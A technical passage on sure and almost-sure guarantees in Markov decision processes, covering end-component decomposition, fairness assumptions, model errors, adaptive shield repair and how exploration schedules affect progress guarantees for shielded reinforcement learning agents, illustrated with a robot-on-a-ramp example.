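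Bansal and Singh work through a six-state example in which a deletion splits a component. At first, P1, P2, P3, P4 and P6 form one strongly connected component, and P5, whose only action leads back to it, forms another. The only link from P3, P4 and P6 to P1 and P2 is an action at P4 that may also lead to P5. Once the algorithm deletes that action, P1 and P2 form one component and P3, P4 and P6 form another. An action at P2 still leads from the first to the second, so the algorithm deletes it too. The MDP's three MECs have the state sets {P1, P2}, {P3, P4, P6} and {P5}. A single search for strongly connected components would have found only two candidates, and the one with five states is not an MEC.

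The decomposition uses post(s, a) but not the exact probabilities, so it depends only on the transition graph, as do the fixed points for the almost-sure region.

### Good end components

An end component is good for an objective if an agent that stays in it and keeps using all the component's actions meets the objective with probability one. For a Büchi objective, a good end component is one that contains a goal state. The agent can reach any state in the component with probability one and then move on to any other, by the same retry argument as for the almost-sure region.

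Computing the almost-sure region for a Büchi objective thus takes two steps. The first finds the good MECs, which are those that contain a goal state, and the second finds all states from which the agent can almost surely reach one of them. From any such state, the agent can go to a good MEC and then keep moving through all of its states forever. No other state belongs to the region, because under any policy that gives the guarantee, the run settles with probability one in an end component that contains a goal state, and every such end component lies in a good MEC.

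In the Büchi variant, the only good MEC is the one with states R and G. The robot can surely reach this MEC from the corridor, by either walk or turn. It cannot reach it almost surely from the lobby, because cross may end in the pit. The region is therefore {C, R, G}, and the nested fixed point gives the same result.

*Model and Objective Separation with Conditional Lower Bounds* (2016) gives a different reduction, which turns the Büchi objective itself into reachability. It adds a lottery at each goal state, where the agent wins a prize with some fixed probability below one and otherwise continues as before. If the agent can visit goal states infinitely often with probability one, it will almost surely win a prize. Conversely, an agent that almost surely wins a prize must be able to return to a goal state after every loss. If G led to the pit instead of the ramp, the robot could still reach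 G once with probability one, but it could not try again after losing. The reduction does not work for the sure guarantee, because an opponent could make the agent lose every time.

A parity objective requires the smallest number that occurs infinitely often to be even, so an end component is good if its smallest number is even. Checking only the MECs is not enough, because a MEC whose smallest number is odd may still contain a good end component. Suppose that in the Büchi variant G has the number 1, the ramp R has 2 and all other states have 3. The smallest number in the MEC with states R and G is then 1, which is odd, but the smallest number in the component where the robot waits at R is 2. Under this objective the robot may visit G only finitely many times, so it wins if it waits on the ramp forever and loses with probability one if it pushes forever.

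*Energy and Mean-Payoff Parity Markov Decision Processes* (2011) finds the good components one even number at a time. In the example, no state is numbered 0, so the first even number that can give a good component is 2. The algorithm removes the states with a smaller number, here only G, and every action that may lead to them. It then decomposes the rest into MECs and keeps those that contain a state numbered 2. The only such MEC consists of R with the action wait. The robot can reach the ramp almost surely from C, R and G, so these three states again form the winning region, but the winning policy is now the one that failed under the Büchi objective.

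The 2011 algorithm also covers objectives that combine parity with a minimum long-run average reward. An end component must then have an even smallest number and allow the agent to earn at least the required average while staying inside it. An agent whose run settles in any other end component meets the combined objective with probability zero. For parity alone, *Multiple-Environment Markov Decision Processes* (2014) likewise describes the best probability of success within an end component as either zero or one, depending only on which transitions are possible.

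*Leveraging the Power of Graph Algorithms* (Svozil, 2021) defines a Streett objective, which pairs requests with grants and requires that every request that occurs infinitely often is also granted infinitely often. If a low battery is the request and a charging station is the grant, an end component is good if it contains a charging station or has no low-battery states. As with parity, a MEC that fails this test may contain a smaller end component that passes, in which the robot avoids whatever drains the battery.

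### Reachability in a single pass

The MEC decomposition also shortens the computation for almost-sure reachability. After removing the pit, the shrinking-candidate algorithm needed another round to remove the lobby, because the robot could still idle there.

*Model and Objective Separation with Conditional Lower Bounds* avoids the repetition by first merging each MEC into a single state. This preserves the winning region because an agent in a MEC can almost surely reach every other state in it, so either all of its states are winning or none are. In the merged MDP, an agent can stay somewhere forever only by remaining in one state. The algorithm can therefore drop a non-goal state as soon as every action except staying put may lead to a dropped state. For the robot, this removes the lobby in the same pass as the pit, because cross may end in the pit and idle counts as staying put. The algorithm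 keeps the ramp because push leads only to the goal or back to the ramp.

After the MEC decomposition, computing almost-sure reachability takes time linear in the size of the model. The whole computation therefore takes at most a constant factor longer than the decomposition.

### What the decomposition costs

For a graph with n vertices and m edges, the classical algorithm may have to search for strongly connected components up to n times, which takes time on the order of n · m. Chatterjee and colleagues describe later improvements, first to m · √m and n², and then to a randomized algorithm whose expected time is linear in m up to logarithmic factors. These graphs represent each random draw as a separate vertex, so n grows with the number of state-action pairs as well as the number of states.

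A symbolic algorithm's efficiency depends on how many set operations it performs and how many sets it must hold in memory at once. The table leaves out constant factors and, for the 2021 algorithm, logarithmic ones.

| Symbolic algorithm | Operations | Sets in memory |
|---|---|---|
| Classical, called BASIC | n² | log n |
| LOCKSTEP | n · √m | √m |
| Chatterjee and colleagues, 2021 | n^1.5 | √n |

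LOCKSTEP's bound is close to n^1.5 when the graph has few edges, but it rises to n² when m is close to n². The 2021 algorithm has a bound close to n^1.5 for every graph. It splits large components before searching them. If some vertices in a strongly connected component are far apart, the algorithm finds a small set of vertices, called a separator, whose removal breaks the component into much smaller pieces. It solves the pieces recursively and merges each end component it finds into a single vertex. Then it puts the separator back one vertex at a time. Each vertex can create at most one new maximal end component, the one that contains it, so the algorithm only has to search around that vertex. If no two vertices are far apart, the algorithm doesn't need a separator because the symbolic search takes few steps.

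For parity objectives with d priorities, earlier symbolic methods needed on the order of d maximal end component decompositions. Chatterjee and colleagues reduce this to the order of log d.

*Quantitative Analysis of ω-Regular Robust MDPs* (2026) extends the decomposition into end components to models whose transition probabilities may vary within given sets. The transition graph is then no longer fixed, so the algorithm solves linear programs to determine which states can form a closed set. For n states, it solves on the order of n³ linear programs. This takes more computation than when the probabilities are known, but the algorithm still runs in polynomial time.

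Worst-case bounds have been a poor guide to speed in practice. Bansal and Singh cite an earlier evaluation in which BASIC was faster than symbolic algorithms with better bounds. Their algorithm, INTERLEAVE, has the same n² bound as BASIC but deletes actions earlier. A symbolic search for strongly connected components picks a state v and computes the set F of all states reachable from v. No path leads out of F, so an action outside F that may lead into it cannot belong to any end component. BASIC deletes such actions only after it has found all the strongly connected components, whereas INTERLEAVE deletes them immediately. In the six-state example, starting from P5, INTERLEAVE deletes the action at P4 before it searches the other five states, so it never groups them into a component that has to be split again.

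Bansal and Singh compared INTERLEAVE with BASIC and LOCKSTEP on 368 models from a standard benchmark collection, with a limit of four minutes per model. INTERLEAVE solved 168 models, including all 149 that BASIC solved and all 128 that LOCKSTEP solved. None of the three solved the other 200. On the models both algorithms solved, INTERLEAVE had an average speed-up of 3.81 over BASIC and 6.41 over LOCKSTEP. These figures average the ratios for individual models, so a few very large gains can raise them considerably, and BASIC was faster than INTERLEAVE on 24 models. The comparison did not include the n^1.5 algorithm, so it does not show whether that algorithm's better bound makes it faster in practice.

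## What must be true of the environment's randomness

Both guarantees assume that the transition graph lists every outcome that can occur. The sure guarantee assumes nothing else about how outcomes are selected, since it holds even if an opponent chooses them. The almost-sure guarantee also assumes that an outcome the agent needs will occur if the agent tries for it often enough.

This extra assumption has two standard forms. Both give the same winning region for reachability, but they can give different regions for more complicated goals. Some real environments satisfy only the weaker form, or neither.

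### Fair runs and fair chances

A run is state-action fair if, whenever the agent takes an action a in a state s infinitely often, every state in post(s, a) follows infinitely often. A policy succeeds under this assumption if every fair run it allows meets the goal. A policy can therefore succeed even if it allows the run on which the robot pushes forever and always fails, because that run is unfair. A policy that allows the robot to wait on the ramp forever does not succeed, because wait has only one outcome and so that run is fair.

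The almost-sure guarantee depends on stochastic fairness, the assumption that the environment draws each outcome with a fixed positive probability, which the designer need not know. Under this guarantee, a policy succeeds if it meets the goal with probability one.

For reachability, the two assumptions seem interchangeable when the policy is finite-state, meaning it has bounded memory. Aminof, De Giacomo and Rubin (2020), in *Stochastic Fairness and Language-Theoretic Fairness in Planning on Nondeterministic Domains*, state that such a policy reaches the goal on every state-action fair run exactly when it does so with probability one.

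If outcomes have fixed positive probabilities, any policy that reaches the goal on every fair run also reaches it with probability one. This is because the unfair runs have total probability zero, by the same argument used to show that limit sets are closed.

The other direction follows by contradiction. Suppose a policy reaches the goal with probability one, but some fair run under it never does. The policy and the MDP together form a finite Markov chain, whose nodes pair a state of the MDP with a memory state of the policy. Because the run is fair, it enters a bottom component (a strongly connected set of nodes with no way out) and visits every node in it. The run never reaches a goal, so the component contains none. The run enters the component after finitely many steps, and those steps have positive probability. The policy therefore has a positive probability of entering a component from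 which it can never reach the goal, which contradicts the assumption that it reaches the goal with probability one.

This argument requires the run to be fair in the chain, but the definition only guarantees fairness in the MDP. The two are the same for a memoryless policy, because each state corresponds to one node, but they can differ for a policy with memory. The second half of the proof is therefore sound only for memoryless policies. The winning regions still agree, because if any policy reaches the goal almost surely, some memoryless policy does too, and that policy also reaches the goal on every fair run.

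### A fair run that chance would never produce

Aminof and colleagues show with a three-state example that the two assumptions differ for other goals. The states are l, m and r, and there is only one action. It leads from l and r to m, and from m to either l or r. The run starts at l, and the goal is for the sequence l, m, l to occur somewhere on the run.

Suppose that m leads to each end with probability one half. Each visit to l then has an even chance of starting the pattern l, m, l, so the pattern occurs with probability one. After twenty moves out of m, the probability that it has not yet occurred is about 1%.

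The run that repeats l, m, r, m forever never contains l, m, l, but it is state-action fair because it moves from m to both l and r infinitely often. The agent has no other action to try, so no policy achieves this goal under state-action fairness. Chance eventually produces any finite pattern that the run has infinitely many opportunities to start, whereas state-action fairness guarantees this only for single steps.

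An environment can be fair without being random. Suppose a mechanical switch at m sends the robot left and right in strict alternation. A designer who counted the outcomes would estimate a probability of one half for each, but the robot would never visit l, m, l in succession.

The same run shows the problem with memory in the reachability proof. Suppose the agent has a second action at m, exit, which leads to a goal, and its policy takes exit only after two consecutive moves out of m have led to the same end. If chance decides where each move leads, the agent eventually takes exit with probability one. On the alternating run it never does, although the run is fair and the goal is ordinary reachability. The policy's memory splits m into several nodes, and the switch can repeat a single outcome at each node while still being fair to m as a whole.

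### Replacing chance with a fair opponent

State-action fairness lets a designer remove probabilities from the model. Banerjee and colleagues do this for stochastic games, which include MDPs as a special case. In each step of an MDP, the agent chooses an action and the environment then selects an outcome at random. The reduction lets an opponent choose the outcome instead, and marks every outcome as a live edge. If the game visits the source of a live edge infinitely often, the opponent must take that edge infinitely often. This condition, called strong transition fairness, is the same as state-action fairness when every outcome in an MDP is live.

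On the ramp, the opponent may make a push fail any finite number of times in a row, but not forever. The agent can surely win against this restricted opponent from exactly the states where it can almost surely win when outcomes are random. The theorem covers generalized Rabin conditions, which can express every ω-regular objective once the model records enough history.

Banerjee and colleagues add that any strategy that wins against the fair opponent also wins against random choices, but the converse is guaranteed only for memoryless strategies. For example, the policy that waits for the same end twice in a row uses memory, and it wins against random choices but loses to an opponent who alternates. They also note that probabilistic choice is a stronger assumption than strong transition fairness, using an opponent who alternates between two successors as the example.

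An advantage of the reduction is that fairness need not come from chance. Banerjee and colleagues mention a robot that can rely on other robots to always eventually clear a narrow passage, because they all have distant goals. In one of their case studies, a resource manager for a network protocol relies on a scheduler that keeps giving every thread a turn. The protocol can deadlock when both of its queues are full and a failed packet must return to one of them. Their tool, Fairsyn, found a strategy that prevents deadlock by adding no new packets to the broadcast queue while the output queue is full. Fairsyn solved the largest version, with about 87 million vertices and 90 million live edges, in 203 seconds.

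That speed depends on the special form of the assumption. General methods for fairness add a separate condition for each live edge, and the running time grows with the number of conditions. On randomly generated benchmarks, a version of the tool that used such a method failed to finish within two hours whenever there were more than four live edges.

### Fairness on the product

The theorem about fair opponents and the l, m, r example differ in where fairness has to hold. This explains why a designer can replace chance with fairness for every ω-regular objective under the theorem, even though the replacement fails for a simple objective in the example.

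The theorem concerns objectives defined by which vertices of the game graph occur infinitely often. Whether l, m, l occurs depends on the order of visits, so the graph with vertices l, m and r cannot express this goal. The usual remedy is an automaton that reads the run and records what the goal depends on. The product of the MDP and the automaton has a state for each pair of an MDP state and an automaton state, and the goal becomes a condition on visits to the automaton's accepting states.

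For this goal, the automaton must record whether the robot was last at l or at r. The product therefore has two copies of m, one for when the robot comes from l and one for when it comes from r. The alternating run always goes right from the first copy and left from the second. This run is unfair in the product because it visits the first copy infinitely often but never moves from there to l. An opponent that must be fair on the product eventually has to make that move, which completes the pattern.

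Outcomes with fixed positive probabilities are fair on every finite product with probability one, because the probability of moving from m to l does not depend on the automaton's state. Fairness on the original MDP alone does not guarantee fairness on every finite product. Aminof and colleagues prove that forming the product preserves the answer under stochastic fairness but not under state-action fairness, where the product can have a solution even though the original problem has none. They found that three published planning algorithms, including an earlier one by De Giacomo and Rubin, were presented as handling state-action fairness but, because of this mistake, are correct only for stochastic fairness.

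A designer who can expect only state-action fairness needs a different construction. Aminof and colleagues build an automaton that accepts a run if it meets the goal or is unfair in the original MDP, then look for a policy whose runs are all accepted. A run is unfair if some state-action pair occurs infinitely often but one of its outcomes occurs only finitely often, and this is easy to express as a Rabin condition. The worst-case running time is doubly exponential in the length of the goal formula, and they prove that this growth is unavoidable, as it is for stochastic fairness. When the model has a compact description, their bounds leave a gap between exponential and nondeterministic exponential time in the size of that description.

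### Strong and strong-cyclic plans

Researchers in AI planning make the same distinction under other names. Their standard model, fully observable nondeterministic (FOND) planning, uses a transition graph in which each action has a set of possible outcomes without probabilities. A strong plan gives a sure guarantee because it reaches the goal whichever outcomes occur. A strong-cyclic plan may retry an action that fails, and it reaches the goal if every possible outcome of a repeated action eventually occurs. For reachability, the strong-cyclic plans are the ones that give an almost-sure guarantee, with the same qualification about plans that use memory. Walking from the corridor is a strong plan, and pushing on the ramp until it works is a strong-cyclic one.

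Planners for each type usually build the fairness assumption into the solver. *Flexible FOND Planning with Explicit Fairness Assumptions* (2021) points out that users then cannot combine different assumptions in one problem. Its extension, FOND⁺, includes the assumptions in the problem and accepts a policy if all fair runs reach the goal. A designer could then assume that pushes on the ramp are fair while treating a gate controlled by a rival as adversarial. The resulting region would lie between the sure and almost-sure regions, because retrying would count as progress only where the designer has reason to expect it to work.

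### When repeated attempts do not help

Suppose the model gives the push action a success probability of 0.3, but someone has locked the door at the top of the ramp. The almost-sure shield keeps allowing an action that can never succeed, as with the welded door.

Repeated failures are evidence that the door is locked, but a designer can use that evidence only after committing to a probability of success for each push. Suppose the designer thinks there is a 1% chance that the door is locked, and that each push on an unlocked door succeeds with probability 0.3. After thirteen failures, the door is more likely locked than not, and after twenty, the probability that it is locked is about 93%. A shield built from the transition graph alone can't support this calculation, because the graph doesn't include a success probability.

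An adversary can violate the assumption without locking the door. If someone watches the robot and holds the door shut whenever it pushes, the outcome depends on the robot's behavior, so even a large sample of earlier attempts is little help in predicting the next one. Only a sure guarantee covers this case.

Hidden state can cause a similar failure even when the measured frequency is right. Suppose half the doors in a building are permanently locked and each of the others opens with probability 0.6 per push. Over many doors, 30% of first pushes succeed, as in the model. But a robot that keeps pushing a randomly chosen door gets through with probability one half, not one. Its attempts are not independent, because each failure makes it more likely that the door is locked. Adding the lock to the state would split the ramp into a locked and an unlocked version, and only the unlocked one would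 be in the almost-sure region. The robot might still be unable to tell which one it was on.

If transition probabilities change over time, the almost-sure progress guarantee can fail even when every attempt has a positive chance of success. Suppose the robot's first push succeeds with probability 0.3 and each failure halves the next push's chance of success. The probability of never succeeding is the infinite product 0.7 × 0.85 × 0.925 × …, which is about 0.51. If the chance falls more slowly, to 0.3/n on attempt n, the robot still succeeds with probability one because the chances sum to infinity.

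The almost-sure guarantee therefore holds without exact stationarity, as long as each outcome the model relies on has at least some fixed probability ε > 0 on every attempt, whatever happened before. The actual probability may vary with the weather or the robot's battery. No such ε exists for a locked door, nor does one exist in the building with hidden locks or on the drifting ramp, where the chance of success, given the failures so far, falls towards zero.

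### Errors in the transition graph

A designer who doubts the model may add outcomes that might be possible, to be safe. This always preserves the sure guarantee, because every real run is still a run of the larger model, so a policy that succeeds on every run of the model succeeds on every real run. The extra outcomes can shrink the winning region and cause the shield to block useful actions, but the guarantee still holds in every state that remains in the winning region.

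The effect of an extra outcome on the almost-sure guarantee depends on where that outcome leads. If the model includes a fall into the pit that cannot happen, the shield becomes more restrictive, but if it includes a success that cannot happen, the shield may wrongly guarantee that the agent will reach its goal. Four possible errors in the robot's model show the difference.

| Error in the model | Sure guarantee | Almost-sure guarantee |
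|---|---|---|
| Includes a fall into the pit after push, which cannot happen | holds, with the same region | holds, but the region no longer includes the ramp |
| Includes success after push, but the door is locked | holds from the corridor | fails on the ramp |
| Omits that walk may leave the robot in the corridor | fails | holds, because the robot can walk again |
| Omits that walk may end in the pit | fails | fails if the robot walks |

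Neither guarantee tolerates every error better than the other. The third error, a harmless failure that the designer forgot, invalidates the sure guarantee's deadline but leaves the almost-sure guarantee intact. A designer who is unsure whether an action ever fails may therefore prefer the weaker, almost-sure guarantee. The second error is more dangerous for a shield that relies on retries, because a designer can easily add a success edge to the model and the algorithm needs only one.

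Anand and colleagues describe a related difficulty for shields that lack access to the true MDP. An abstraction has to over-approximate the possible outcomes for safety and under-approximate them for liveness. They leave to future work developing abstractions that do both while still measuring how much the shield interferes.

A designer who can supply both approximations can combine them using the live edges of Banerjee and colleagues. The graph includes every outcome that might occur, and the designer marks as live only those that are certain to have a positive probability. The only change to the almost-sure computation is that an action that may fail to make progress now qualifies a state only if one of its live outcomes makes progress. An outcome that may have zero probability can therefore count against an action but not in its favor. The result is the sure region if no edges are live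 and the almost-sure region if all of them are.

On the ramp, the region depends on one edge, the success of push. It is {C, R, G} if the designer marks that edge as live and {C, G} otherwise. The designer still has to decide whether the door can open, but that decision is now explicit in the model.

### Infinitely many states

In a finite MDP, the size of the probabilities does not affect almost-sure reachability as long as they stay positive, but it can in an MDP with infinitely many states. For example, suppose a walk on the numbers 0, 1, 2, … starts at 1, steps left with probability 0.4 and right with probability 0.6, and stops if it reaches 0. There are no actions to choose, so whether the walk reaches 0 depends only on chance.

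Let q be the probability of reaching 0 from 1. The walk either steps left at once, or steps right to 2 and must then descend by one twice. Each descent has probability q, because the odds are the same at every position. This gives

q = 0.4 + 0.6q²,

which has the solutions 2/3 and 1. The correct one is 2/3. To see this, let qₙ be the probability of reaching 0 within n steps. Then q₀ = 0, and qₙ₊₁ is at most 0.4 + 0.6qₙ². If qₙ is at most 2/3, so is qₙ₊₁, and therefore the limit cannot exceed 2/3. From 10, the walk reaches 0 with probability (2/3)¹⁰, or about 0.017.

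If left and right each have probability 0.5, the equation becomes q = 0.5 + 0.5q², whose only solution is 1, so the walk reaches 0 almost surely. The transition graph has not changed, so no algorithm that uses only the graph can give the right answer in both cases.

The retry argument for finite MDPs fails here because it requires a fixed lower bound on the chance of success from every state. The walk can drift arbitrarily far away, and from position k the chance of going straight to 0 is only 0.4ᵏ. State-action fairness does not help either. The run 1, 2, 3, … visits each position only once, so it is fair without ever stepping left. It never reaches the goal, even with equal odds, where the walk succeeds with probability one.

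Truncating the model can hide the problem. A backlog of tasks may behave like this walk if new tasks arrive faster than a robot can finish them. If the designer caps the backlog at 100 by ignoring further arrivals, the model becomes finite and the robot clears the backlog almost surely. But if each step adds a task with probability 0.6 and finishes one with probability 0.4, this takes about 2 × 10¹⁸ steps on average, starting from a single task. The guarantee is correct for the capped system, but it does not carry over to a real backlog that can grow without limit.

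### Detecting and repairing a wrong assumption

A shield can also check its assumptions while the agent is running. *Adaptive GR(1) Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* develops such a shield for GR(1) specifications, which separate requirements on the environment from requirements on the system. Each set can include initial conditions, rules that apply at every step, and conditions that must hold infinitely often. If the environment breaks one of its step-by-step rules, the original shield's guarantees no longer apply.

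When the adaptive shield detects such a violation during the run, it pauses the agent and starts a repair. A learning program first weakens the environment assumptions until they permit what has just happened. A synthesis program then checks whether the system can still meet its guarantees under the weaker assumptions. If the system cannot, the synthesis program produces a strategy by which the environment could force the system to violate them, and the learning program uses this strategy to find weaker guarantees. The loop ends with a specification that the system can meet, and the synthesis program builds a new shield from it.

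The repaired specification always allows the observed run, and neither the assumptions nor the guarantees become stricter. The current state is also inside the new winning region, so the agent can continue. However, the agent may no longer be able to do everything the designer originally wanted. When the old requirements have become impossible, the repair recovers a guarantee by weakening them.

In the first experiment, a mine pump must run after high water but stay off after methane. The original specification assumes that high water and methane never occur together. In the test environment they sometimes do, so the two requirements conflict, and the adaptive shield changes the pumping rule to apply only when there is no methane. The learning agent is a deep Q-network (DQN) trained for 200,000 steps, and the results for learning agents are averages over ten random seeds.

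| Controller in the changed environment | Success rate | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed controller for the original rules | 0.00 | −821 |
| Fixed controller for the repaired rules | 1.00 | −1,018 |
| DQN without a shield | 0.00 | −672 |
| DQN with a fixed shield for the original rules | 0.00 | −747 |
| DQN with the adaptive shield | 1.00 | −765 |

The adaptive shield overrode the agent's action on 19% of steps and complied with the repaired rules in every test episode. It earned less reward than the unshielded agent but considerably more than the fixed controller, which also complied. Two safe reinforcement learning methods that train agents to respect constraints succeeded throughout training but had a success rate of only 0.01 in the changed environment.

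In the second experiment, an agent plays the Atari game Seaquest, where a submarine rescues divers and must not run out of oxygen. The original model assumes that oxygen falls by one unit per step, but in the test it starts falling by two once the level reaches 48. A fixed shield for the original model had a success rate of 0.00, while the adaptive shield and a shield that had the correct model from the start both had a rate of 1.00. The average rewards of these last two were 58.8 and 75.6, but results varied too much across the five training runs to distinguish them. The specification already had a variable for the faster oxygen loss, so the repair only had to remove an assumption about when it could occur. A change that the designer's variables cannot express would be harder to repair.

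Success in both experiments means compliance with safety rules. In Seaquest, the only rule counted is that the oxygen never runs out, and the published repair log shows that the shield dropped two requirements that the submarine keep rescuing divers. In the mine, an extended specification also requires high water to clear eventually, but the success rate does not measure this. The experiments therefore show that repair can restore safety after the dynamics change, and that progress remains possible under the new specification, though the shield does not enforce it.

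For the mine, the progress requirement also depends on the assumption that methane is absent for two consecutive steps infinitely often. Without this assumption, constant methane could keep the pump off forever. No finite observation can disprove it, because the methane might still clear later. The monitor can warn an operator after a long wait, but the warning does not trigger a repair.

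## How the agent's own randomness helps and harms

The almost-sure shield lets the robot wait on the ramp forever. If the robot picks among its allowed actions at random, it will eventually push often enough to get up the ramp. Learning agents usually randomize to explore, so the designer may get progress without adding anything to the shield. Whether this works depends on how the agent randomizes, and random choice can make arrival extremely slow.

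### Fair policies reach the goal

A policy is fair if it takes every allowed action infinitely often in each state it visits infinitely often. Junges and colleagues prove that a fair policy that takes only allowed actions reaches the goal with probability one from every state of the winning region. Their theorem also covers agents that cannot observe the full state, though the proof is simplest for agents that can.

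A memoryless policy that gives every allowed action a positive probability reaches the goal with probability one from any state in the winning region. Allowed actions never lead out of this region, so the policy and the MDP together form a finite Markov chain on it. With probability one, a run of this chain enters a bottom component, which it cannot leave, and then visits all of the component's states infinitely often. Each of these states is in the winning region, so some path of allowed actions leads from it to a goal state. The chain can follow this path, because the policy takes each action on it with positive probability and each outcome on it is possible. Since no path leaves the component, the goal state must be in it.

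As long as the robot's policy gives push a positive probability, {G} is the only bottom component. If that probability drops to zero, {R} becomes a second bottom component, and a robot that turns to the ramp never leaves it.

Junges and colleagues sketch this proof for fair policies in general, but a policy with unlimited memory produces an infinite chain, which may have no bottom components. The theorem still holds, and the proof can instead use the states and actions that occur infinitely often on a run. Fairness means that these include every allowed action in each such state, and with probability one they also include every possible outcome of those actions. A path of allowed actions that starts among these states therefore never leaves them, so they include a goal state.

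This second argument requires only that the environment be state-action fair, so a fair agent reaches the goal even if a mechanical switch strictly alternates the outcomes. It also covers Büchi objectives, because it shows that a goal state occurs infinitely often.

The robot can reach G with probability one without being fair. It does so if it always pushes, which is unfair because the robot never waits. The advantage of fairness is that it treats all allowed actions alike, so an agent can satisfy it without knowing which of them make progress.

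### A filter for policies it does not know

A winning policy doesn't need randomness. *Parity Objectives in Countable MDPs* notes that deterministic memoryless policies are enough for all parity objectives in finite MDPs. The designer could compute such a policy and run it in place of the agent's, but then the agent would no longer choose any actions.

A shield that only filters actions does not choose the agent's policy. To guarantee progress under every policy, it would have to break every end component without a goal, for instance by permanently blocking pause and wait. If the agent is fair, the shield can leave all these actions available, because the agent may pause or wait often but will not do so forever. The guarantee then holds only for fair policies.

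Carr, Junges and colleagues state the theorem in this form in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (2022). They call fairness a mild assumption and give the example of a policy that takes every allowed action with positive probability.

A shield can preserve the agent's randomness or add to it, depending on how it replaces blocked actions. Heck and colleagues define a projection that removes the blocked actions from the agent's distribution and rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to one. Rescaling never lowers the probability of an allowed action, so if the agent gave every allowed action at least 5%, each still has at least 5% afterwards. If the agent proposed only blocked actions, the projection chooses uniformly among the allowed ones.

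On the ramp, the shield replaces jump with push or wait with equal probability. An agent that always proposes jump therefore succeeds on each step with probability 0.15 and reaches G after 6.7 steps on average. An agent that always proposes wait never reaches G, because the shield allows wait and does not replace it.

### Greedy deployment

Many learning algorithms explore during training and then deploy a greedy policy, which always takes the action with the highest estimated value. A greedy policy need not be fair, and better training does not necessarily make it fair.

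Suppose each push reduces the robot's reward by 1, waiting leaves it unchanged and reaching G adds 3. A push has an expected immediate reward of 0.3 × 3 − 1 = −0.1, so the optimal policy on the ramp is to wait forever, whatever the discount factor. During training, the robot picks one of its two allowed actions at random on 10% of steps and waits on the rest. It therefore pushes on 5% of steps and reaches G after about 67 steps on average. A designer who watches long enough sees it reach G in every training episode, but it never does so once it switches to its greedy policy.

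Raising the reward for G above 10/3 would make pushing worthwhile, but that threshold depends on the push succeeding with probability 0.3. If the probability were 0.001, the reward would have to exceed 1,000. The shield needs only the transition graph, whereas a guarantee that relies on rewards also needs the probabilities.

The replacement rule can also be greedy. In *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the shield applies to a deterministic policy and replaces only disallowed actions. The implementation uses Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action in each state, and substitutes the allowed action with the highest estimate. Under that rule, an agent that proposes jump but prefers waiting to pushing would wait forever.

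Carr and colleagues require every policy in the training sequence, including the final one, to satisfy the specification. For the final policy, the fairness theorem guarantees this only if the agent keeps randomizing after training. A designer who wants to keep some exploration can train the agent to account for it. *Convergence Results for Single-Step On-Policy Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms* (Singh, Jaakkola and colleagues, 2000) shows that SARSA, an algorithm that learns the value of the actions the agent actually takes, can converge to the best policy among those with a fixed amount of exploration. That policy may differ from the best one without exploration. In the paper's three-state example, the better action in one state changes when half of the agent's actions are exploratory, because the agent may then take a penalized action one step later.

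### Exploration that fades

Between constant exploration and none are schedules that reduce it over time. Suppose the robot starts on the ramp and pushes at step t with probability 1/t², waiting otherwise. If it has not arrived before step t, it arrives there with probability 0.3/t². The probability that it never arrives is

∏ₜ (1 − 0.3/t²) = sin(π√0.3) / (π√0.3) ≈ 0.575,

where the product runs over t = 1, 2, 3, … and the equality is Euler's formula ∏ₜ (1 − x²/t²) = sin(πx)/(πx) with x² = 0.3. The first push is certain and fails with probability 0.7, so all the later steps together lower the probability of failure only from 0.7 to 0.575. Even if the door were locked and the robot kept trying forever, it would push only π²/6 times on average, or about 1.6.

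From the second step on, this policy gives both allowed actions a positive probability, yet it is not fair. Carr and colleagues' example can therefore fail for a learner whose action probabilities shrink towards zero. It is correct for a memoryless policy in a finite MDP, whose finitely many positive action probabilities have a minimum.

The progress guarantee on the ramp depends on whether the probabilities of pushing add up to infinity. With 1/t instead of 1/t², they do, so the robot arrives with probability one. But after a million steps there is still a 1.2% chance that it has not arrived, and its expected arrival time is infinite.

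A schedule of 1/t can fail if the agent needs two exploratory steps in a row. Divide the ramp into a lower and an upper half and let every push succeed, so that one push takes the robot to the upper half and another takes it to G. If it waits on the upper half, it slides back down. Both halves are in the winning region, and waiting is allowed on each. The robot pushes at step t with probability 1/t, so it pushes at both t and t + 1 with probability 1/(t(t + 1)). For a robot that stands on the lower half at step 10, these probabilities add up to

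1/(10 · 11) + 1/(11 · 12) + 1/(12 · 13) + … = 1/10.

The robot therefore has a probability of at least 0.9 of never arriving. On such runs it climbs to the upper half infinitely often but, with probability one, pushes there only finitely often, so the policy is not fair. The clock keeps running while the robot is elsewhere, so the chance of exploring is lower each time the robot returns to the upper half.

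Counting visits to each state separately removes the problem. Singh and colleagues study learning policies that are "greedy in the limit with infinite exploration", or GLIE. Such a policy takes each action infinitely often in every state it visits infinitely often, and its choices become greedy in the limit. If the agent chooses among allowed actions, the first condition is the same as fairness. One GLIE schedule is to explore with probability c/i on the i-th visit to a state, where c is a constant between 0 and 1. These probabilities add up to infinity in every state the agent keeps visiting, even if the visits are rare.

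That alone is not quite a proof, because the usual Borel-Cantelli lemma requires independent events, and what the agent learns from one choice affects the next. Singh and colleagues use an extended version, by which, with probability one, an action occurs infinitely often exactly when its probabilities, each conditioned on the history so far, add up to infinity. They also assume that every state is reachable from every other, which is not true of the robot's MDP. But they need this assumption only to show that the agent visits every state infinitely often, which the theorem on fair policies does not require.

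A second schedule applies to Boltzmann exploration, which chooses each action with probability proportional to e^(βQ), where Q is the action's estimated value. A larger β makes the policy greedier. On the i-th visit to a state, the schedule sets β to the logarithm of i divided by the gap between the highest and lowest estimates there. Each of the m actions then has probability at least 1/(m · i), which is again enough for fairness.

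A robot that explores in this way on the divided ramp reaches G with probability one, but slowly. Suppose it pushes with probability 1/(2i) on its i-th visit to each half. After a million visits to the lower half, it will have climbed to the upper half about seven times, and the probability that it never pushes in seven visits there is about 0.21. For a Büchi objective, a robot that prefers to wait would keep returning to G forever, but less and less often. If the designer switches exploration off after a fixed number of steps, the guarantee no longer holds, because all later exploration probabilities are zero.

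### How long a random agent may take

A lower bound on the agent's randomness gives a bound on the waiting time. Suppose the agent takes every allowed action with probability at least ε, whatever the history, and every possible outcome of those actions has probability at least p. In a winning region with n states, some path of at most n − 1 allowed actions leads from any state to the goal. The agent follows it with probability at least (εp)ⁿ, so the probability that it fails to reach the goal within n steps is at most

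1 − (εp)ⁿ.

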